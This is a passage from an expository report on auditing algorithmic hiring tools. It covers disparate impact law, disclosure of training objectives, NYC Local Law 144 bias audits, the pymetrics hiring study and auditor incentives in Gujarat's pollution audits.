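| Business justification | Defendant | Its scores identify people who will sell well | A business goal, and proof that the scores serve it |
| Less discriminatory alternative | Plaintiff | Another tool would serve that goal equally well with a smaller gap | The same goal, and data for comparing the tools |

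An output test can provide everything in the top row. If it finds equal selection rates, a disparate impact claim against the tool fails without anyone having to ask what the tool predicts. A strict constraint on selection rates therefore protects a secret objective better than a lax one. A limit of 0.80 allows a considerable gap, which the employer may then have to justify.

The employer can sometimes defend the tool without knowing its training objective. It could show that high-scoring applicants went on to sell more, as it might for a written test. But it has to name a goal and produce evidence about it, and the impact ratio contains neither. If the vendor's tool turns out to predict something else, such as willingness to accept low pay, the employer may discover in court that it has no defence.

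Scholars disagree about why the law prohibits disparate impact. Kleinberg and colleagues describe one rationale that treats an unjustified disparity as a sign of a hidden motive the plaintiff cannot prove directly, and another that disregards motive and aims to stop practices that keep traditionally subordinated groups down. The rationale matters for audits because a difference in outcomes is only a clue to a hidden motive under the first, but is itself the harm under the second.

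### First-year sales and two-year sales

The hiring tool's sales target comes from a hypothetical lawsuit in which women accuse a real-estate company of discrimination. Kleinberg and colleagues first imagine the trial without an algorithm. The plaintiff has more schooling than the men the company hired. The company replies that it cares more about work experience, which her lawyers call an excuse invented afterwards. The managers reveal nothing when they testify, and the court cannot tell who is right.

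When an algorithm screens applicants, the plaintiff's lawyers ask for the screener, the trainer and the data. Their experts find that the screener treats similar men and women alike, which rules out disparate treatment. They also find that the company trained it to predict sales over an employee's first year, and that this objective has a disparate impact on women. Training it to predict sales over two years would avoid that impact, with little net effect on the company's total sales. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that the employer would have difficulty defending its choice.

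The plaintiff in this example wins because of evidence about the training objective. An auditor with black-box access could have reported the gap between men and women, but could not have shown that a small change to the target would remove it. The example is invented, though, and assumes that the better target costs the company almost nothing. In a real case, the experts would need two-year sales records, which cover only the people the company hired and kept.

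Kleinberg and colleagues also show how a gap in scores divides into parts. Let D(v) be the average of a quantity v in group A minus its average in group B. For each applicant, let f be how good an employee the person would really be, g the target variable, h the best prediction of g from the inputs the developer supplied, and t the score the tool actually gives. Then

D(t) = D(f) + [D(g) − D(f)] + [D(h) − D(g)] + [D(t) − D(h)]

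The equation holds because every term on the right except D(t) cancels. D(f) is the real difference between the groups, which may itself result from unequal schooling or other disadvantages. The bracketed terms are the bias added by the choice of target, the choice of inputs and the training procedure.

In the hiring tool's audit, 40% of group A and 32% of group B would reach the quota, so D(g) is 0.08. Suppose the groups differ by only 0.02 in the share who would be good employees in the long run, and that D(h) is 0.11 and D(t) is 0.12. The target then accounts for 0.06, or half the gap in scores. The inputs add 0.03 and the training adds 0.01. An auditor with only the scores can calculate the total of 0.12 but not how much each source contributes.

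Kleinberg and colleagues would let plaintiffs trace a gap to its source by comparing the firm's target with other outcomes it has on record, its inputs with those its competitors use, and its training sample with the whole pool of past applicants. A firm whose choices are unusual might have to justify them, though Kleinberg and colleagues do not regard any of these comparisons as sufficient proof of discrimination. Outside experts with access to the target, inputs and training data could also train their own model. If it predicts the target much better than the developer's model does, the developer may have trained its model badly on purpose.

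Such access would also let a court quantify a business justification. One algorithm might select workers who are 1% more productive than those another selects, but reduce minority hires by 10%. Kleinberg and colleagues leave open whether that gain is large enough, since the answer depends on values. A court needs to know what the algorithms are meant to achieve before it can state this choice.

### A model in which disclosure ends discrimination

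Three of the same researchers later made a mathematical argument for disclosure with the economist Ashesh Rambachan. *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) models a regulator that oversees many firms, each with a fixed number of places to fill. Some firms are prejudiced, meaning they give less weight to what members of the disadvantaged group would achieve. The regulator does not know which firms are prejudiced or which characteristics predict good work. It can only decide which characteristics firms may use and whether they may use group membership.

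Suppose a prejudiced firm values the output of group B at 80% of its true worth. An applicant from group B with a predicted output of 70 then counts as 56, and ranks below someone from group A with 60. If the regulator bans the use of group membership, the firm can look for a substitute. Say that a certain hobby has nothing to do with performance, but nine out of ten applicants who list it belong to group B, compared with one in ten of the others. On average, the firm values

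an applicant with the hobby and a predicted output of 70 at (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8) × 70 = 57.4

an applicant without it and a predicted output of 60 at (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8) × 60 = 58.8

and so still prefers the weaker applicant.

The regulator could ban the hobby too, but it doesn't know whether the hobby predicts good work at some firms. Each characteristic it allows may make honest firms more accurate and also give prejudiced firms another way to exclude people. Rambachan and colleagues measure discrimination as the share of prejudiced firms whose selection rule differs from that of an unprejudiced firm in the same position. When people make the decisions, some discrimination remains even under the best available regulation if prejudice is strong enough to change how firms rank applicants.

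Algorithms change this result if firms must disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule. The regulator can then see that the hobby doesn't predict performance and prohibit its use, while allowing every characteristic that does. The model assumes that characteristics associated with lower output are more common in the disadvantaged group. Once firms can use only predictive characteristics, any that suggest an applicant belongs to that group also lower the applicant's predicted output. A prejudiced firm therefore ranks applicants in the same order as an unprejudiced one, and the level of discrimination falls to zero.

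If firms disclose only the decision rule, the regulator is no better off than it was with human decision-makers. It can see that a firm marks down the hobby but not whether there is a good reason. This seriously challenges the case for secrecy, because seeing the whole rule already gives the regulator more than black-box access would.

However, the regulator in the model cannot limit the impact ratio or any other measure of the outputs, and external fairness audits rely on such limits. The result therefore does not show how well disclosure would compare with an enforced limit. Rambachan and colleagues leave a wider choice of policies to future work. The model also omits the drawbacks of disclosure, such as copying by competitors.

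The proof by Rambachan and colleagues also assumes that everyone agrees on which outcome to predict. They acknowledge that people may disagree about what makes a good employee, and they cite the health-care product that predicted cost instead of illness. Their proof therefore supports disclosing the data and training procedure once the target is settled. The argument for disclosing the target rests on cases like that product and on the hypothetical lawsuit over first-year sales.

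Rambachan and colleagues also question the use of fairness constraints in training. They show that a regulator who built the algorithm herself would train it to predict as accurately as possible, using every characteristic including group membership. She would then promote equality by setting different cut-offs for each group. A private employer that did the same might be liable for disparate treatment.

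### Searching for a less discriminatory model

The last step of a disparate impact case has attracted particular interest because developers can often build many models that are equally accurate overall but select different people. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that when a model has a disparate impact, a less discriminatory model that performs equally well almost always exists, and that firms should have a duty to look for it.

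The hiring tool shows how this is possible. It selects 150 people from group A and 120 from group B, and 216 of them would reach the quota. Another tool could replace six of the people selected from group A with six from group B. If three people in each group of six would reach the quota, the second tool would still select 270 people, 216 of whom would reach it, and would still be correct for 802 of the 1,000 applicants. But the impact ratio would rise from 0.80 to 0.875 (126/144).

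Someone still has to find a model that makes those replacements among new applicants. Laufer and colleagues show that good results on existing records are not enough. For example, a rule could select every past employee who reached the quota and every later applicant. It would be perfectly accurate on the old data and have no disparity on the new data, but it would be useless for choosing whom to interview. A plaintiff who has seen all the records can nearly always construct a rule that outperforms the defendant's model on those records.

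Laufer and colleagues point out that a court has no held-out data for evaluating a proposed alternative. They recommend a reasonableness standard, under which a court would project the alternative's performance on new people and consider factors such as its complexity. An auditor could help the court by collecting new applications after the plaintiff submits the alternative model. Those applications would allow a fair comparison of selection rates within weeks, but not of first-year sales.

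The search is also computationally hard. Laufer and colleagues proved that finding a model with less disparity and no loss of usefulness is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. They do not expect this to stop firms in practice. In their experiments, randomly generating alternatives of the same type as the original model sometimes reduced the disparity on new data without reducing usefulness. They also describe a more systematic method from Gillis and colleagues, who used mixed-integer programming (optimization in which some quantities must be whole numbers) to find less discriminatory linear models while limiting both false positives and false negatives.

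An outsider can do some of this without the developer's help. An auditor who has past applications and a record of who reached the sales quota could train several models, measure the hiring tool's accuracy through black-box access, and look for a model that is equally accurate but has a smaller gap. But the auditor has to choose a measure of success before calling the two equally good. If the auditor chooses the sales quota and the employer wants people who will stay for two years, the employer can reply that the alternative serves a different purpose.

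Laufer and colleagues avoid this difficulty by taking the data and the prediction target as given, while noting that a plaintiff could challenge either. In a lawsuit, the employer supplies the missing measure in its defence, because it has to say what business goal the tool serves. An auditor working before any lawsuit has no such statement, but a standard-setter could require one, and the employer could provide it without disclosing how the developer trained the tool. The auditor could then search for alternatives that serve the stated goal, though the search would not reveal a better target that nobody had thought to state.

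A model that uses race may be a good alternative that the law forbids. Kleinberg and colleagues simulated college admissions with data on American students, holding the share of admitted students with a low grade average at 14%. Black students made up 7% of those admitted when the model ignored race and 19% when it used race. They write that courts would be very uncomfortable with the second model, and suggest that this discomfort might be a mistake.

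### What European authorities can see

EU directives define indirect discrimination as a neutral practice that puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Secrecy can count against an employer. In a 1989 case involving the Danish company Danfoss, employees could not tell how the pay system worked. The EU's Court of Justice held that if women there earned less than men on average, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate.

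The EU's AI Act also regulates the software itself. It classes most tools for screening job applicants as high-risk and requires their providers to prepare technical documentation. Under Annex IV of the Act as adopted in 2024, the documentation must explain the main design choices and what the system is "designed to optimise for". The hiring tool's developer would therefore have to write down the tool's objective and make it available to the authorities, but would not have to publish it.

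For some systems, a notified body, an independent organisation authorized to check products, must also examine the documentation. Under Annex VII, it can have full access to the training, validation and test data where relevant and necessary. It may see the trained model and its parameters only if other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient. The assessor therefore starts with the objective and examines the inside of the model last, which is almost the reverse of an audit with black-box access. But the Act lets providers of hiring tools assess their own products, so usually no outside body will examine such a tool before it goes on sale. National authorities can demand the documentation and data later, and must keep them confidential.

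These duties do not yet bind hiring tools. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amending regulation postponed the main deadline for this class of high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2, 2027. The deadline for other high-risk systems is in August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, says in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are more cosmetic than real and only give Brussels more time.

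EU data protection law already gives individuals some rights against secret scoring. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The firm had resisted explaining the assessment, citing trade secrecy. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the interests on both sides. National law may not automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

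The ruling does not require companies to publish their algorithms, and the court said that a complex formula would not be an adequate explanation. It suggested that a company might instead tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. Anyone with black-box access can work that out, so a developer might satisfy this part of the law without revealing what it trained the model to predict.

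### The federal retreat in the United States

American federal policy has moved against disparate-impact claims. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies, in Executive Order 14281, to give low priority to enforcing statutes and regulations to the extent that they impose disparate-impact liability. That September, the Associated Press reported that the EEOC would close its pending disparate-impact charges by the end of the month. In December the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

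The Office of Legal Counsel went further in its June 2026 opinion on the EEOC's guidelines. It adopted the view that disparate impact is a way of detecting motive, and said that the law reaches only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, a report for Courthouse News, lists three changes the office proposed:

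- An employer would need to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose.
- A plaintiff would have to show that the challenged practice itself caused the disparity.
- A plaintiff would have to produce evidence of an alternative that is less problematic and serves the employer's purpose equally well.

Under this reading, predicting first-year sales would be easy to justify, even if predicting two-year sales would be fairer. The plaintiff would still need to know what the employer wanted from the tool to propose an equally effective alternative, but the employer would be under less pressure to explain it. An audit of selection rates alone would have little legal force.

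The opinion also threatens the fairness constraint. According to CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws with guidelines that pressured employers*, the Justice Department accused the EEOC of effectively pressuring employers to consider race in hiring and promotion. One could make the same complaint about any enforced limit on the impact ratio by race, because an employer close to the limit has a reason to consider race when choosing a tool or a cut-off. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal to withdraw the guidelines had gone to the White House for review.

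Workers can still sue because Congress wrote the disparate impact test, including the plaintiff's right to propose an alternative, into Title VII in 1991. But they may find it harder to obtain the evidence without the EEOC's help.

Several states have kept or strengthened their own rules. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact regulations in December 2025 that cover automated hiring tools. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on protected groups. California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, make evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim over an automated system.

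Massachusetts has applied the doctrine to a lender's model. In July 2025 its attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student-loan company. The state alleged that Earnest's model had put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, and that the company had failed to test its models for disparate impact.

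## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires employers to have their automated hiring tools undergo a "bias audit", which it defines as an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor. The city began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that New York was the first jurisdiction in the world to mandate bias audits for commercial algorithmic systems. The city's rules specify the measure the auditor must calculate, but they don't require the vendor to disclose what it trained the tool to predict.

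### Who must commission an audit

The duty falls on employers and employment agencies, even when a vendor built the tool. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the official guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, explains that the law covers jobs done at least part of the time at an office in the city, and remote jobs attached to such an office. The law applies to screening at any stage of hiring or promotion, but not to searching a résumé bank for people who have not applied.

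An employer may use a hiring tool only if an auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also give candidates who live in the city 10 business days' notice that it uses such a tool, and tell them which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses.

New York City requires a bias audit of a hiring tool only if the tool "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in some other way. An employer that gives the tool's score 60% of the weight and a manager's opinion 40% therefore needs an audit, but a competitor that uses the same tool with the weights reversed does not.

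### Selection rates and scoring rates

For a tool that sorts applicants into "interview" and "reject", the auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. The auditor may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data.

In an example in New York City's rules, the tool selected 7 of the 17 people in one category of Native American or Alaska Native applicants, for a ratio of 0.789. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been about 0.90.

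For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample. This "scoring rate" replaces the selection rate, so the auditor does not need to know any employer's cut-off, but few employers interview half their applicants. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and 52 from group A and 48 from group B score above the median. The published ratio of group B's rate to group A's is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, 14 from group A and six from group B, the ratio of interview rates is 0.43.

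Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio that a tool must meet. The department's guidance states that the law does not require any specific action based on an audit's results, though other discrimination laws still apply. In the notation used earlier, the city has chosen the measure g but has not set a tolerance ε. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.30 complies with the law if it publishes that figure.

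The published summary must give the date of the audit, the data source, the number of applicants, rate and impact ratio for each category, and the number of people whose category is unknown. New York City's penalty schedule sets penalties for an employer that skips the audit at $375 for a first violation, $1,350 for a second and $1,500 for each one after that. Each day the employer uses the tool without an audit is a separate violation.

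### Whose applicants the auditor counts

The auditor normally uses "historical data", the records of a tool's decisions on real candidates. Employers that use the same tool may pool these records, and an employer may rely on an audit of the pooled data if it contributed some of the data or is using the tool for the first time. The department's guidance adds that the employers who pool data need not have been hiring for the same type of position.

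If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data instead. The department has set no requirements for test data and no standard of statistical significance. It forbids auditors to infer anyone's race or sex, so they cannot use the method Meta used to estimate race from surnames and addresses.

### How many employers posted an audit

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits as a job seeker might. The researchers randomly sampled 391 employers from a list made up largely of firms that had recently hired Cornell graduates. The students searched each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles for up to 30 minutes, and the researchers then checked the students' findings.

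Of the 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted a report and 12 a notice. The search could not detect notices that employers sent only to people who applied.

These figures do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer without a posted audit might have no such tool, or might use one but give its score too little weight for the law to apply. It might also have commissioned an audit and kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because an outsider can confirm compliance but not noncompliance. Of the 26 employers that replied when contacted, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One used automated tools elsewhere but chose not to use them for jobs in New York.

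The published audits looked favourable. The 18 employers had posted 13 distinct reports containing 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers may have published only good results. Auditors interviewed for a companion study supported the second explanation. They said that many, if not most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. This evidence is anecdotal, but employers do have a motive to withhold bad results. Fines for one continuing violation could reach $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination suit.

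### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, gathered every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one position or set of positions. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had an audit.

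In this larger collection, 53% of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, not by sex alone.

The result is compatible with Wright and colleagues' finding that nine of 386 ratios (2.3%) were low. Their reports contained about 30 ratios each. If low ratios occur at random at that rate, about half of all reports of that length will include at least one.

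Gerchick and colleagues doubted that many of the figures described the tools' actual effects. Of the reports, 75% used historical data, 16% used test data, and 9% were unclear about which they used. One audit used scores from a random number generator. Another used test data in which every group had the same selection rate. Some employers' reports on tools from the vendor HireVue contained identical results, perhaps because the employers had pooled their data. Readers often could not tell how much of an audit concerned the employer that posted it. In 54% of audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate.

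Missing information about race and sex was a more widespread problem, affecting 83% of audits. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far it could move a ratio. If a group has a applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and another x applicants did not state their group, then the group's true selection rate lies between

s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x)

In the audit of the hiring tool, the tool selected 120 of group B's 500 applicants, or 24%, and group A's rate was 30%, which gives an impact ratio of 0.80. Suppose another 200 applicants had left the demographic question blank. Group B's rate could then be anywhere from 17%, if all 200 belonged to group B and the tool rejected them, to 46%, if they all belonged to it and the tool selected them. With group A's rate held at 30%, the impact ratio could be as low as 0.57, or group B could be the more selected group.

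On this worst-case assumption, 70% of the published ratios for which the number of missing people was known could have been below 0.8. The researchers accept that the missing applicants probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the share fell to 28%.

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The review found the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to its 311 helpline never reached the department responsible. The operator told one test caller to complain to the employer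 that was supposedly breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, from DCI Consulting, a firm that conducts bias audits.

The department had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as audit quality, auditor independence and public posting. All 32 had published audits that researchers at Cornell or the American Civil Liberties Union had already located, so the comparison does not cover employers that published no audit.

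The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Its commitments included tracking complaints properly, checking whether employers renew their audits each year, and consulting the city's technology office. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding unreported violations, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

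The Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (August 2026) still described the city's requirements as an annual audit, a published summary and a notice to candidates. It warned employers that enforcement could tighten quickly if the department carried out the recommendations.

The same paper describes a new Connecticut law that borrows from New York's but drops the audit. From October 2027, employers there must tell applicants and employees what an automated tool is for, what personal data it analyses and where the data come from. Courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing, but the law does not require testing. Connecticut will thus require some disclosure of a tool's purpose but no check on its outputs, roughly the reverse of New York's approach. An employer could presumably describe the purpose as "identifying strong sales candidates" without saying that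 the target variable is first-year sales.

### Four million applications to one vendor

The largest study of hiring tools in use shows how much the choice of data can affect an audit. The study, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), used records from pymetrics, a company whose software screened applicants for other firms. The records covered about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The company could ask the researchers to remove confidential information before publication, but it could not veto their findings.

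Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in its own database. The model recommended any applicant who scored at least 0.5. Pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it.

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from white people, 56.8% from Hispanic people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people. Every impact ratio was well above 0.8, as the company's researchers had found in earlier work.

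Bommasani and colleagues then separately examined each position for which at least 30 applicants had stated their race. They counted a position as having an adverse impact on a group if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after a correction for testing many positions. The correction is designed to keep the expected share of false findings to at most 5%.

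| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio, all positions pooled | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations at the most selected group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Combining positions into broad occupations, such as management or sales, hid nearly all of these disparities. Bommasani and colleagues expect they undercounted the disparities, because about 60% of applicants had not stated their race and many positions had too few applicants who had.

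The data come from one vendor and predate the city's enforcement of Local Law 144. The vendor's games also differ from the résumé screening that many employers use. The study shows that pooling can conceal disparities on a large scale, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in the audits New York employers have published.

### How pooling hides a disparity

Stanford HAI's summary of the study, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, illustrates the effect with warehouse and finance jobs. Suppose a tool recommends 50% of group A for either job, but 70% of group B for the warehouse job and 30% for the finance job. If equal numbers from each group apply for each job, the pooled rate is 50% for both groups and the impact ratio is 1.0, although the ratio for finance is 0.60. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, says in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't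 mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) that they found roughly this pattern.

Pooling can mislead even if the tool disfavours the same group in every job. Here, most of group B applies to the warehouse, where the tool recommends most applicants:

| | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 240 of 800 (30%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 0.67 |
| Warehouse | 160 of 200 (80%) | 480 of 800 (60%) | 0.75 |
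| Pooled | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 520 of 1,000 (52%) | 1.30 |

Group B does worse in both jobs, but in the pooled figures the tool appears biased against group A, whose impact ratio is 0.40/0.52 = 0.77. Pooling can also create a disparity where none exists. If the tool recommended 30% of finance applicants and 80% of warehouse applicants, whatever their group, a group that applied mainly for finance jobs would have a lower pooled rate.

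Federal guidelines call for assessing adverse impact job by job. The city's guidance does not address the difference between pooled and separate results, and Bommasani and colleagues note that its worked example appears to merge data from all positions and employers. They recommend that auditors measure each position separately, although this makes samples smaller and results less certain. An employer that fills a position only once may never have enough applicants for an audit.

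### The same people rejected again and again

Bommasani and colleagues also asked whether relying on one vendor leads many employers to reject the same people. Among the nearly 36,000 people who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10% every time. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and the models rejected 4% of them, about 20 people, every time.

Even if employers decide independently, some people will be rejected every time by chance. To account for this, the researchers calculated how often all the applicants would have been rejected if a different one were chosen at random for each position. The actual rate of repeated rejection was higher for every number of applications they examined.

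The likely reason is that pymetrics kept each person's game results for 330 days and reused them for new applications. Models that weighted the same traits similarly would then tend to produce the same result for an applicant. In 42 cases, different employers used the same model.

For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an earlier experiment that had sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, which did not all share one vendor. Repeated rejection was about as common as it would be if the companies had decided independently. The comparison is imperfect because the experiment covered only entry-level jobs and counted calls from employers rather than software recommendations.

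The researchers then had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them. Nobody applies for every job, however, and when the simulation limited people to positions linked to their own by shared applicants, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

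These results do not show that the rejections were mistaken. The researchers had no measure of how well anyone would have done the job, and some people may have been poor candidates for every position they sought. An impact ratio would not reveal the pattern, because finding it requires records that track each applicant across employers.

### Faults of the law and limits of testing outputs

Much of what went wrong in New York came from how the city wrote the law. The city could extend the law to every tool that scores applicants, whatever weight an employer gives the score. This would remove the employer discretion that makes compliance impossible to measure. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool, and that the agency publish all audits in one place. The city could also set a minimum ratio, require audits to report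 results separately for each position and use employers' real cut-offs instead of the median, and ban invented test data. None of these changes would require a vendor to disclose its training objective.

The pymetrics study is good evidence that auditors can measure disparities without knowing how a model was trained. Bommasani and colleagues knew how pymetrics trained its models, but they needed only the models' recommendations and applicants' self-reported race to calculate the impact ratios.

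A minimum ratio would also give employers more reason to withhold bad results. It would do little good unless the city could identify employers that had not published an audit. An employer can now avoid publishing one by deciding that its tool is outside the law.

New York's experience is a poor test of what black-box access can achieve, because the law does not specify what access an auditor should have, and an auditor can produce the required figures from a spreadsheet of past decisions without querying the tool.

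Other weaknesses would remain under a better law, starting with missing data on race and sex. New York's ban on inferring race avoids estimation errors but leaves many applicants out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues recommend reporting how the tool treated people who did not state their race, and an auditor could use those results to narrow the range of possible ratios.

The audit that used random scores accidentally illustrates that a tool can have good impact ratios without being useful. A tool that actually scored people at random would select similar shares of every large group, so its impact ratios would be close to 1. But its scores would not help employers choose among applicants, and the test would waste applicants' time.

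Bommasani and colleagues had data on four million applications, but they could not determine whether a fairer tool would have served the employers equally well. This was because they could not see how pymetrics developed its models or what alternatives it could have built at a similar cost.

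## Who appoints, pays and checks the auditor

The case for auditing a model with a secret objective also assumes that the auditor reports truthfully. In New York, the firm under audit usually chooses and pays its auditor. An auditor who finds fault may lose that client and put off others, while one known for favorable findings can expect more work.

Even if every auditor is honest, a developer can commission several audits on separate samples, publish one that its tool passed by chance, and withhold the others.

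A secret objective makes the conflict of interest worse because outsiders who cannot query the model have little to check the audit report against. If hospitals had known that the health-care product predicted cost, a doctor reading a favourable audit could have asked how the product scored equally ill patients. Someone who knew that the hiring tool predicted first-year sales could train a similar model on other sales records and see whether the published ratio was plausible. Even an auditor who had seen the objective would normally have to keep it confidential.

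### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in Gujarat, India. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how some auditors were assigned and paid.

A 1996 court ruling required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired an audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water emissions, and sent its report to the plant and the regulator. Auditors needed certification, which they could lose for false reports, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet the plants, the auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000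 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, probably too little to cover the required measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were eligible for these audits. For 2009 and 2010, 240 plants stayed in the old system, and a randomly chosen 233 entered a new one with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
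2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

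Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to a sample of plants in the old system. At those plants, 29% of audits falsely reported readings within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were presumably less likely to attract attention than very low ones. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

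In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms' reports under one system with its reports under the other, and the result held, so the difference was not due to one system having more honest auditors.

Plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a separate survey about six months after the last audit visits. The reductions came mainly from the plants with the highest readings. Those plants risked the most from an accurate report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for readings far above the limit.

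Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts together, so they could not tell from the experiment how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. An auditor whose fee did not cover the work would have to skip some of it. The researchers also found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus improved reporting on its own.

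### What carries over to fairness audits

A fairness audit has the same conflict of interest, and a regulator could copy all four parts of the Gujarat system. But there is no agreed measure of fairness, while in Gujarat everyone agreed on what the auditors should measure, and the colleges used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors.

A fairness audit is in one respect easier to check than an audit of a factory's emissions. Emissions vary from day to day, but a second auditor who runs the same 1,000 applications through the same screener should get the same decisions. However, an auditor can mislead readers with accurate numbers by pooling very different jobs, leaving out applicants who did not state their race, or counting errors against an outcome that happens to make the error rates equal. A second auditor who repeated those choices would get the same flattering result. To prevent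 this, the standard-setter would have to fix the choices in advance or let the second auditor make its own.

A second auditor could also draw new applicants, which would test whether the first sample was representative but would add chance error. In the hiring tool's audit, the standard error of the logged impact ratio was 0.105. The difference between two independent audits of that size has a standard error of

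0.105 × √2 = 0.148

Two honest auditors could therefore easily report ratios that differ by a factor of up to 1.34, such as 0.80 and 0.60, so one repeat audit is weak evidence about an auditor's honesty. Many repeat audits give stronger evidence, because the standard error of the average difference falls to 0.148/√20 = 0.033 over 20 audits of this size. If an auditor's ratios were on average more than about 7% higher than the repeat results, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The bonus in Gujarat also depended on an average, over nine pollutants.

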